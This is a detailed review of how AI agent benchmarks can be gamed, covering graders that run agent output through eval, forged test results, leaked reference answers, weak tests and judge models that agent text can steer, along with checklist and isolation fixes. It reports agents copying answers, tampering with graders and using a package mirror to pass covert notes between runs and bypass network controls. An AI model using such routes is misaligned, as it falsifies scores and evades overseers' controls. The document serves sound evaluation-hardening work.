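In 300 of AgentBench's 903 tasks, the agent answers questions about a database. It submits each answer through a tool that should accept only a list of strings, but the grader does not enforce this format. If the answer is text in square brackets, the grader passes it to Python's `eval` function, which runs it as code.

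Wang and colleagues showed that one such answer can replace the grader's comparison function with a version that always reports a match. The grader keeps running between tasks, so every later database task passes as well. The scores on this part of the benchmark then no longer measure performance, even on questions the agent answers honestly. The exploit does not work on the other task types.

Putting the grader in a separate container gives no protection when the grader runs the agent's text as code, because that code has the grader's permissions. In one task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the grader fetched a list of favourite applications from the agent's virtual machine and ran it through `eval` on the grading machine. Code running there could overwrite the scores of all the other tasks.

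The fault is easier to miss when the grader only loads a file. Some data formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code during loading. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), annotators who studied 456 recorded agent runs repeatedly found graders that loaded the agent's submission from such formats.

The Agent-Eval Checklist has four items on input handling. H1 forbids running any text that the agent controls, and H2 calls for parsers that can only produce data. If a benchmark has to evaluate expressions, H3 requires a restricted interpreter without access to files. H4 is the format check that AgentBench's grader omits. These code changes are easy to make, but they make the grader stricter, so benchmark authors need to state the format in the instruction. Otherwise, the grader will fail correct answers that have the wrong punctuation.

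### Permissions the task does not need (V8)

The container that grades AgentBench's database answers runs as root and can reach the host machine's Docker socket, which programs use to start and control containers. Comparing an answer with a database requires neither permission. Combined with the `eval` fault, these permissions would let code in a single answer take over the host. Without them, the fault could still falsify scores, but the damage would be much easier to contain.

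Scores from an overly permissive environment may still be accurate, but the evaluator must rule out more ways the agent could have exploited it before relying on them. Which permissions are unnecessary depends on the task. Repairing `median` does not require root, but some Terminal-Bench tasks involve privileged system configuration. Under item P5, authors should therefore review permissions for each task instead of setting one generous default.

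Internet access is the hardest permission to limit, because many tasks depend on it. Item P3 restricts connections to the hosts that a task needs, but it doesn't limit what the agent does on those hosts. Houlamy and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents were allowed to use a package mirror, a local store of software packages. The agents used the mirror's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs, and later exploited vulnerabilities in the mirror to get around the network controls.

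### Why one fault reaches every task and a patch often fails

Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affect either a single task or the entire benchmark. V1 flaws were less common than those in some other classes, but they tended to affect every task because the tasks share a harness. An agent can also exploit them without understanding the task. On SWE-bench Verified, the same added file works whether the task is to fix a bug in an astronomy library or in a web framework.

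A fault in a shared harness can inflate a benchmark score far more than a loose test in one task. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the loose test can raise the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. With the harness fault, an agent that truly completes 40% of the tasks could score 100%.

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent modify each benchmark to block the exploit, then audited the new versions. SWE-bench Verified's new harness rejected patches that add pytest configuration files, so the next exploit put its code in an ordinary project file. Terminal-Bench's new harness placed secret random markers around the test output to prevent forged results elsewhere in the log, but the agent being tested could still replace the shell that ran the tests and put false results between the genuine markers. FrontierSWE's clean-up script looked for a trustworthy copy of Python, but it also accepted backup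 copies that the agent could have made.

Each patch closed one route for tampering but left the agent's code able to influence the evidence the grader read. According to the paper, "a code-only patch cannot move the trust boundary back into place". The best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's data came from a different user account, process or container from the agent's.

V3 is often easier to repair locally, because replacing `eval` with a parser for plain data stops the grader from running the agent's output as code at that point. This change blocked the exploit in AgentBench and OSWorld. In NetArena, a network-management benchmark, the patch only limited the functions that the agent's code could call. The code still ran inside the grader's process, so it could alter a shared library that the grader used to compare answers.

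### What isolation prevents and what it costs

The checklist items on isolation and permissions address different parts of the problem, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Checklist item | What it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| I1. Run grading code outside the agent's container | Interference from replaced programs and leftover processes, as in Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE | A second environment for each task; difficult if the result is a running service |
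| I4. Copy the agent's files out before inspecting them | Interference while the grader reads the files | Authors must decide which files count; too many let in tampered ones, too few cause false fails |
| I3. Make tests and scoring scripts read-only | Overwritten tests, as in SWE-Lancer | Cheap, but leaves the programs that run the tests exposed |
| I5. Verify grading scripts before running them | Use of altered scripts | The check must itself run out of the agent's reach |
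| I6. If the two must share an environment, separate them by operating-system permissions | Reading or writing of the grader's files from the agent's account | Of little use if the agent has root, which some tasks require |
| P1, P3. Grant only the capabilities and internet hosts that the task needs | Routes that depend on root or on outside services | Authors must work out each task's needs; a missing permission makes the task impossible |
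| P2, P4. Keep the host's controls out of reach and its folders read-only where possible | Takeover of the host through a fault in one container | Little, unless the task involves managing containers |

A second environment takes work to set up because the tasks have different software requirements. According to Epoch AI, each SWE-bench question needs its own sandbox to reproduce the exact state of the project. One team originally needed several days to run 300 of the tasks, and still needed several hours with 32 machines in parallel.

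Two studies have tried to measure how much isolation helps. Zheng and colleagues took 178 task packages on which agents had demonstrably cheated, and worked out which of the recorded exploits each measure would have made impossible. A separate environment for the grader was by far the most effective. It removed 82–95% of the exposed packages in each of four categories:

- the agent sees protected information
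- it controls something that belongs to the grader
- it passes undeclared material to the grader
- it supplies the score itself

Running the agent without root removed roughly half of the exposed packages in the first two categories. Making task files read-only removed a third of those in the second category. Blocking the network removed only 2%, because nearly all the recorded exploits were local.

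Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to a separate sandbox and let agents attack again. They chose which files to copy to the sandbox by running each reference solution and recording what it changed. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 solved the task honestly, and how often it passed without solving the task when told to cheat, as shares of attempts.

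| Condition | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Cheating with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% |
| Cheating with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% |

The last row looks much worse than Zheng and colleagues' estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues counted the existing exploits that separation would remove, whereas Zeng and colleagues also let agents look for new ones. Separation makes the published exploits largely useless but offers little protection against a strong agent that can study the grader. The stable honest score also makes separation look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose only tasks that an agent could still solve after the move.

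Some cheating remained partly because too much still passed from the agent's environment to the grader's. In a task based on the astronomy library Astropy, the harness copied the whole project folder into the new container, so the agent's versions of the tests could replace the real ones. The researchers' automated repair then changed the harness to copy only the file the agent had to fix and had the grader supply its own tests.

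This arrangement still runs the agent's code alongside the tests. SplitBench, a framework built by Houlamy and colleagues, separates those as well. After the agent stops, SplitBench copies the agent's changed files into a fresh container. A small program there receives only the test inputs, runs the agent's code on them and returns the outputs. A grader outside the container compares the outputs with the expected answers, which it keeps outside too. For `median`, the container would receive `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and return a number, and the grader would check whether it was 2.5. Even if `stats.py` took over the entire container, it could only return a number, which would pass only if it was correct.

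SplitBench also starts a new container for each test or group of tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a single program that must work in both Python and C. The original grader ran the program as Python and as C in the same environment, so the Python run could replace the C version with a program that printed the expected answer.

Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The original and converted graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes, and in twelve the agent being tested had changed or added test files. Because of isolation, the graders for two converted tasks also wrongly rejected seven submissions outright for containing symbolic links, a kind of file shortcut. The agreement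 figure excludes this error.

Fourteen of the 22 tasks that did not convert were unsuitable by design because their results included running services, privileged settings or speed targets, which are difficult to judge from copied files. The separation is also incomplete for 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks. To save effort, these still rely on the container's own report on regression tests, which check that existing features still work and can number in the thousands. An agent could forge that report, but not the checks on the new feature.

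A stronger sandbox would not have been an adequate substitute. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a virtual machine enforces its boundaries more reliably than a container, but the known attacks on grading use access that the benchmark gives the agent. An agent that can write to the reward file in a container can also do so in a virtual machine.

The team then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It succeeded in 64 of 307 completed attempts. None of these passes exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, although the model had been told not to try to escape the container. In three cases, the submitted code took over the small program in the container and returned plausible outputs without the required implementation. Two passes came from mistakes in the conversion, 47 from tests that were already too weak in the original benchmark, and 12 from answers that were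 already public.

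## Reference answers the agent can reach

Keeping the grader away from the agent stops the agent from forging a result, but the agent can still pass by copying the correct answer if it can reach it. Wang and colleagues class this flaw as V2 (answers shipped with the test), whether the answer is in a local file or at a public web address. CAISI judges solution contamination by what a person could do in the real situation that the benchmark imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a bug can read the library's documentation but cannot see how someone else later fixed the same bug.

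A copied answer, like the repaired `stats.py` in the backup folder, is correct, so better grading does not solve this problem. An evaluator has to control what the agent can read or examine how it reached its answer.

### Files, version history and leftover data

WebArena keeps the reference answer to each task in a configuration file. The agent works through a web browser that can also open local files through `file://` addresses, so it can open the configuration file, read the answer and submit it. The exploit by Wang and colleagues used this route on all 812 tasks, but on tasks that use a judging model, it also had to fake the model's replies. CAISI had a similar leak in Cybench, where agents found a solution string accidentally left in a readable configuration file.

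A task's version history can also contain the answer. In SWE-bench, a project's Git history may extend past the bug report and include the fix. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the official fixes.

A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 percentage points, so without copying the model would have scored between about 61%, if it could have solved none of those tasks itself, and 81.4%, if it could have solved them all. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified but does not explain the change from 81.4%, so it is unclear whether this is a corrected figure.

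Epoch AI prevents this by deleting all Git history dated after the bug report when it creates each container. CAISI also searched its logs for the problem. It found that Claude Opus 4 had read later changes to a project, including one to the relevant tests, but it found no case of a model viewing the official fix.

Leftover data is harder to notice because it may not be in a file. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench did not clear the correct results from GPU memory. A submitted program could read beyond the memory assigned to it and return those results without computing anything.

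### CAISI's search of its own logs

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched for cheating with language models as reviewers, because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. The search system is built on Inspect, the open-source framework CAISI uses for evaluations. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating, so false alarms are unlikely. The language models may have missed cases, however, so the rates are lower bounds. The logs came from evaluations run for other purposes, so the models tested and the number of attempts differ between benchmarks.

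Cybench's 40 tasks come from past hacking competitions, and contestants often publish walkthroughs afterwards. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters "HTB", which begin the secret string, and submitted the match. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once. Hamin and Edelman report a rate of 0.3% across the Cybench logs.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install packages. The model o3 used it to fetch the newest version of the code from GitHub, or to install the library's latest release and read its source. CAISI's 0.1% rate for this benchmark comes from two successes across 498 tasks and five models. Both were by o3, so its rate was 0.4%. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they show that an average can hide a difference between them.

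Manual checks are also unreliable when cheating is rare, and CAISI warns that spot-checking may miss it. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a copied answer, a random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including one. A reviewer would need to read about 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the copying.

### Benchmarks that require web searches

An evaluator cannot simply disconnect an agent whose task is to search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied such agents on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

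- Benchmark metadata: the search results include addresses that name the benchmark or belong to sites that commonly host such questions.
- Question context: a page contains the question's wording or source, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer: a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They detected metadata leaks by matching web addresses, and context leaks by measuring the longest stretch of text a page shared with the question. A language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. On one benchmark, this judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks that human annotators identified, with no false positives.

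Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent from Alibaba. The table shows how often it retrieved a page with the answer, calculated from the published question counts, and its accuracy with and without web search.

| Question set | Questions | Explicit answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
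| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Explicit leaks explain little of the improvement on the two hardest sets. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, but the agent retrieved the answer to fewer than 1% of questions. The older sets leak more, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. Leakage also depends heavily on the agent. For 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer.

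The study's main finding is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on the whole subset (24.8%) and on the questions without a metadata leak (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did better on questions without such a leak, perhaps because it searches longer on difficult questions. Only three of the 149 exam questions had an explicit leak, so directly copied answers could have added at most two points.

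Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores give a more direct estimate. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require an agent to find information online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detection system flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways during a multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 flagged questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five of the answers were still correct.

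For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers as wrong. The reruns suggest that this lowers the scores too much, since a model that finds a leaked answer may also be able to reach it without the leak. Anthropic refers readers to a separate post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness could make contamination worse, because a model that identifies the benchmark can search for its answer key instead of researching the question.

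On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic uses a blocklist to keep the search tools away from known sources of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviews every transcript, people check the ones it flags, and answers confirmed as copied count as incorrect. A later version of the detection system found three cases that the original had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Answers memorised in training

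A model can also have memorised an answer because the benchmark was in its training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks. Models that had seen a task in training were also more likely to pass it. OpenAI attributes this to their exposure to details that the tests required but the instructions left out. Memorisation can therefore let one model pass a faulty task that an equally skilled model would fail without it.

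Memorised and retrieved answers need different remedies. Cutting off the internet does not remove what a model has already learned, and reviewing transcripts may reveal nothing, because the agent can write a memorised fix without looking anything up. Filtering the training data leaves any answers in the environment available to the agent. Yang and colleagues describe removing overlaps with common benchmarks from IQuest-Coder-V1's training data, but this could not stop the model from reading fixes in the version history.

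CAISI separates solution contamination from training contamination and notes that solution contamination can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model. V2 likewise concerns answers the agent can reach during a run, and the Agent-Eval Checklist has no item on training data. ABC covers both problems, with access during a run under task validity and protection against earlier exposure under reporting.

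### What the checklists require

Four items deal most directly with answers available during a run.

| Item | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ABC T.4 | Clear all old data and state before a new task starts | Answers in the task's own files or version history |
| ABC T.5 | Fully isolate the agent from the ground truth | Where to look for leaks |
| Agent-Eval I2 | Keep reference answers, gold files and grading criteria out of the agent's file system | Answers that the agent can download |
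| Agent-Eval P3 | Allow only the internet hosts that the task needs, or none | Answers on a permitted host, such as newer code on GitHub |

Read-only files (I3) are not a substitute for I2, because the agent can still read the answers.

P3 is simple to apply when the task needs no network connection. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and installs the required packages in advance. This reduces coverage slightly. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems, and one typical reason is that their tests need the network.

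### Public answers and private test sets

All 5,000 question-and-answer pairs in NetArena's MALT section, which asks questions about network graphs, are in a file in a public code repository. An agent can get full marks by finding its question in the file and returning the stored answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that "isolation cannot help", though an evaluator can prevent lookups during its own runs by removing the file and disconnecting the network. Those steps do not remove the answers from a model's training data or stop a developer from building them into a scaffold before submitting it to a leaderboard.

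MLE-bench shows how hard it is to hide answers that are already public. Its 75 tasks come from competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest platform, and in many of them the agent predicts labels for rows of test data. Test rows come from the competitions' original training files, which are public and include the correct labels. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmark. The patch removed the hidden answers from the tested agent's container but kept the internet connection, which some agents need to reach their language models.

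The next exploit downloaded the original Kaggle data and matched the test rows to it by their ID numbers. Where the benchmark had replaced those numbers, the exploit matched the other columns instead. It succeeded on 74 of the 75 tasks. It failed on the last one because the patched grader required a score better than the gold-medal threshold, and a perfect submission only equalled it. Wang and colleagues recommend a private test set with anonymous row numbers. New numbers alone would not prevent the matching, because the other columns can still identify a row.

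Evaluators sometimes keep using the public portion of a benchmark for convenience. For example, GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, has 450 questions, but according to Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, its leaderboard scores agents on the public validation set of 165. An agent with a browser could look for the published answers, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether any agent did.

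Private tasks can help estimate how much public exposure affects scores. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, draws on both public and private code repositories. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months. That rise could reflect greater skill, contamination or both. Contamination would be a plausible explanation if a model did much worse on private tasks and the evaluator had evidence that the two sets were equally difficult.

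Keeping tasks private does not fix a flawed grader. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks, but agents still passed by crashing the target server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating of this kind in 4.8% of the logs, a much higher rate than for the lookups on Cybench. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to audit, and an evaluator that cannot run the model itself must send the questions to the company that does.

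Renewing the tasks protects against memorisation if they are newer than the model's training data, but an agent can still look up the answers if the tasks come from real bugs whose fixes are already online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new questions automatically, which avoids that problem, but the generator then needs protection. NetArena's questions follow public templates, such as adding a node to a graph or counting the nodes that remain. Wang and colleagues found that a program could derive code equivalent to the reference solution from a question's wording, so they recommend generating new questions from private templates.

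## Graders that accept wrong or empty work

An agent that can't alter the grader or look up the answers can still pass with bad work if the grader's check is too weak. Wang and colleagues list three classes of such checks: V4 for judging models that the agent's text can steer, V5 for loose string matching, and V6 for graders that check an easier property than completion of the task. ABC covers the same flaws in its 20 outcome-validity items.

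Suppose an agent truly completes 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the grader accepts all correct work but also passes 10% of the other 70 tasks, the 7 false passes raise the agent's score to 37%. Weaker agents gain more, since an agent that truly completes 80 tasks would gain only 2 points. If the false-pass rate *p* is known, the true share can be calculated from the reported score *r* as (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), here (0.37 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.30. In practice, *p* differs between agents because it depends on the kind of wrong work they submit. For example, an agent that truly completes 35 tasks and has a false-pass rate of 3% would also score about 37%.

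The table shows what common graders check, and which ABC items and BenchJack classes apply.

| Grading method | What the grader checks | What it should check | ABC items | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | The answer equals or contains the reference text | The answer is right | O.a.1–2, O.b.1–3, O.h.1–2 | V5 |
| State comparison | The final database or files match a stored state | The agent handled the request correctly | O.g.1–3 | V6 |
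| Unit and end-to-end tests | The program passes the chosen cases | The program does what the instruction asks | O.d.1–2, O.f.1–2 | V6 |
| Fuzz tests | The program agrees with a reference program on generated inputs | It agrees on all valid inputs | O.e.1–3 | V6 |
| Judging model | A model approves the agent's text | The text meets the criteria | O.c.1–2 | V4 |
| Success endpoint | A server received a request, or a log contains a certain word | The intended attack caused that signal | O.g.1–3 | V6, V7 |
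| Quality measure | A metric passes a threshold | The work is good | O.i.1 | V6 |

### String and substring matching

ABC's two items for whole-string matching protect correct answers. The grader should accept equivalent expressions (O.a.1) and tolerate extra words (O.a.2). An easy way to tolerate extra words is to search for the reference text anywhere in the answer, but this lets in wrong answers too. Three more items therefore apply to substring matching:

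- O.b.1: the grader handles negation. A search for "refundable" also accepts "not refundable".
- O.b.2: an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer.
- O.b.3: the reference is complex enough to prevent guessing. If it is just "4", many unrelated replies will contain it.

WebArena fails all three in Zhu and colleagues' item-by-item assessment. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that could answer every task with the numbers from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a". This reply passes many tasks whose reference is a small number or a yes-or-no answer, and the agent never has to read the question.

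Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%. In their introduction they attribute the 5.2% to string matching, but in their detailed findings they attribute the whole range to string matching and the judging model together, so it is unclear how much of the overstatement comes from string matching alone.

The Agent-Eval Checklist is more specific. It tells benchmark authors to require exact or near-exact matches for short answers (S1) and to deal explicitly with commas, currency symbols and units in numbers (S4). If the grader simplifies answers before comparing them, authors should test that code on pairs of answers that should not match (S2). For example, code that strips punctuation would turn "1.5" into "15", so the grader would accept 15 when the correct answer is 1.5. Authors should also include adversarial answers in the grader's own tests (S5).

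ABC has separate items for answers at the end of multistep reasoning. The instruction should specify the answer format (O.h.1), and a random guess should have little chance of success (O.h.2). Cybench satisfies both, since its secret strings are too complex to guess.

### Comparison of system states

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a company's written policy. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and for some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, so the expected database is the original one. A null agent that never looks anything up also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged.

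Zhu and colleagues measured this with a null agent and a "spamming" agent that outputs all the data in the database.

| Test agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 38% | 6.0% |
| Spamming agent | 40% | 9.6% |

The spamming agent gains its extra 2 and 3.6 points on tasks where the required text appears word for word in the database. Running the benchmark repeatedly would not expose either agent. One of τ-bench's measures counts only tasks that an agent passes in all *k* attempts, which penalises real agents for inconsistency. The null agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k*.

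A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the null agent. All of its passes could have come from tasks that required no action, so the score alone doesn't prove that it ever completed a booking change. An agent that scored 60% would have earned at least 22 points from tasks that did require action.

The comparison is strict when a task requires a change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed recorded runs through the official scoring function. A successful run scored 1, but it scored 0 after the researchers corrupted one database write. A run with a wrong required answer also scored 0. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), somewhat fewer than Zhu and colleagues found. The weakness is therefore concentrated in tasks that require neither a database change nor specific text in the answer.

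These tasks also make it harder to correct other errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ-bench results where the grader had never run on many of one scaffold's attempts, so the leaderboard counted them as failures. Replaying the agents' actions and grading them raised the scaffold's accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged. The correction makes the comparison with other scaffolds fairer, because the same lenient rule now applies to all, but it doesn't show that the agents served the customers in those tasks well. On tasks that require a write, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but all 23 newly passed attempts were genuine successes because they contained the required write.

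ABC has three items for state comparison. O.g.1 requires the grader to recognise every final state that correct work can produce. O.g.2 requires it to check parts of the system that the agent should not have changed. WebArena and OSWorld fail O.g.2 because they inspect only the relevant part of the system, so an agent could change the right setting, delete an unrelated file and still pass. τ-bench satisfies O.g.2 by comparing the whole database, but it fails O.g.3, which requires a target state that trivial actions are unlikely to reach.

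A grader that checks only the final database cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from inaction. On their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend measuring the process alongside the outcome. If a refund is forbidden, the grader could check that the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the right reason for refusing. It should accept any sensible way of looking up the booking, or it will fail correct work.

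### Unit tests and end-to-end tests

SWE-bench takes its tests from the code changes that fixed each bug. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may not catch other mistakes. In one task, the plotting library seaborn needs a curve-fitting function, `PolyFit`, to handle missing values in its inputs *x* and *y*. In the official test, *x* and *y* are missing from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch drops missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. It passes the test but fails when only *x* has a missing value.

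Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, searched for such gaps systematically:

1. GPT-4o reads the bug report and the project's code, decides where new tests belong and writes them.
2. The researchers run the new tests on the official fix and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests.
3. If the official fix and a patch give different results, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

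With the official fix as the standard, nobody has to work out the right output for each new test. But two correct programs can differ in details the bug report leaves open, so the manual review is essential. Writing the tests cost an average of $1.60 per task.

The method found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although 93 professional developers had screened them. The new tests showed that 92 (15.7%) of the 584 agent patches that had passed on those 26 tasks were wrong.

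Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads the test log misread entries that ran over several lines. For one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a required test. Correcting the program changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. The two corrections together exposed 169 wrong patches, a few of which failed under both.

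These corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard, or 24.4%. ABC's statement that 24% of the top 50 positions were incorrect comes from this figure. Removing the 169 false passes lowered scores on the 500 tasks by an average of only 0.75 percentage points per agent, but ranks changed because many agents had similar scores. For example, Amazon's agent led with 55.0% and devlo had 54.2%, but Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

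The count of 26 tasks is a lower bound. The method compares passing patches with the official fix, so it cannot examine tasks that no agent had passed. It also used only one model to write tests.

Under ABC, authors should verify the correctness and quality of their tests, for example by human review (O.d.1), and measure test quality objectively (O.d.2). Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified the point for O.d.1 but not for O.d.2. The UTBoost results show that a benchmark can satisfy O.d.1 and still have inadequate tests, because even experienced developers struggle to notice missing cases. Code coverage, a common objective measure, also has limits. A program that lacks the sorting step can pass the three `median` tests even when they run every line of it. Planting known mistakes and counting how many the tests catch would measure test quality more directly.

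Two more items apply to end-to-end tests, which run a whole application as a user would. The tests should exercise all relevant parts of the code (O.f.1) and give the same result each time (O.f.2). SWE-Lancer loses a point on O.f.2 because its tests use fixed time limits, so a slow machine could change the result.

### Fuzz tests

A fuzz test generates many inputs automatically and compares the agent's program with a reference program on each one. KernelBench grades programs for graphics processors this way. More inputs don't necessarily make the test stronger, because they may all be of the same kind. KernelBench varies the numbers in its inputs but never the inputs' shape or memory layout, so a program that works only for the usual layout still passes.

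ABC's three items for fuzz tests require authors to cover edge cases such as empty inputs (O.e.1), to vary data types, memory layouts and value ranges (O.e.2), and to generate inputs that affect the output (O.e.3). KernelBench fails all three, which gives it an outcome-validity score of 0.

Zhu and colleagues give two examples of tasks that fail O.e.3. The first is to compute relu(*x* − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, *x* − 2 is always negative, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero passes. Better inputs would fix this. The second is to compute mean(softmax(*x*)). Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that ignores the input values and returns 1/*n* is therefore correct for every input, and the only remedy is to change the task.

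To estimate the effect of weak fuzz tests, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated programs for each task in KernelBench's first level. They asked the model o3-mini to find possible flaws in the programs and write a test for each flaw, and checked the tests by hand. They ran these tests on all the programs from an earlier project, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. One incorrect program read uninitialised memory whenever it used more parallel threads than there were numbers to process. The estimate covers only one system's programs, so KernelBench may overstate other agents' results by more or less.

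### Judging models

A judging model can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it can also accept a wrong one. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. On tasks whose reference answer is "N/A", the judge also accepts an empty reply.

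ABC's O.c.1 requires evidence that the judge is accurate, self-consistent and in agreement with humans. Zhu and colleagues apply this item inconsistently. In their main findings, they say that WebArena violates it, but in their item-by-item report, they give WebArena the point because its authors had measured the judge's accuracy. The item requires evidence but sets no minimum accuracy, which may explain both verdicts.

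O.c.2 requires the judge to resist manipulation, the subject of V4. WebArena inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions, so an agent can write that the request has been satisfied and that the judge must mark the answer correct. CAR-bench has the same flaw, and an agent can hide such a message in an HTML comment. The full WebArena exploit by Wang and colleagues faked the judge's replies instead of persuading it, so its success rate doesn't show how often a real judge would obey. They rated V4 and V5 flaws as less severe than most of the others they found.

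The Agent-Eval Checklist has five items on judges:

- J1: mark off the agent's text with clear delimiters.
- J2: remove or escape anything in it that looks like an instruction.
- J3: require the judge to reply in a fixed format.
- J4: give the judge specific claims or actions to assess, not the full record of the run.
- J5: compare the judge's verdicts with rule-based checks where possible.

*Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, compared a judging model with a set of programmed checks on the same 3,689 runs. The two agreed on 93% of them. The judge passed 201 runs that the checks failed, and the checks passed 52 that the judge failed, which might suggest that the judge was too lenient.

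In a human audit, however, requiring both graders to approve would have removed a few false passes but added many false fails. The auditor graded 120 runs from an earlier version of the tasks without seeing either grader's verdict. The auditor passed 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed and 19 of the 24 that only the programmed checks had passed, so most disagreements arose because one grader had rejected good work. But these were ordinary runs, and a judge that is accurate on them may still be easy to manipulate.

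### Endpoints that report success: the CVE-Bench revision

CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, defines eight standard goals, and its grader checks for a signal that the agent has achieved one. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe using ABC to find signals that could appear without the intended attack.

One of these signals was the request to a forbidden server, which agents could send themselves. The team became suspicious during pilot runs, when an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model for this work, kept succeeding at a complex task that required building a malicious web server.

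The other major flaw was in how CVE-Bench checked for time-based SQL injection, an attack on a database whose contents the attacker cannot see directly. The attacker adds a condition to a query, such as "if the password starts with A, wait five seconds", and times the response. Repeating this with different conditions gradually reveals the data. CVE-Bench searched the database log for `SLEEP`, the command that causes the delay.

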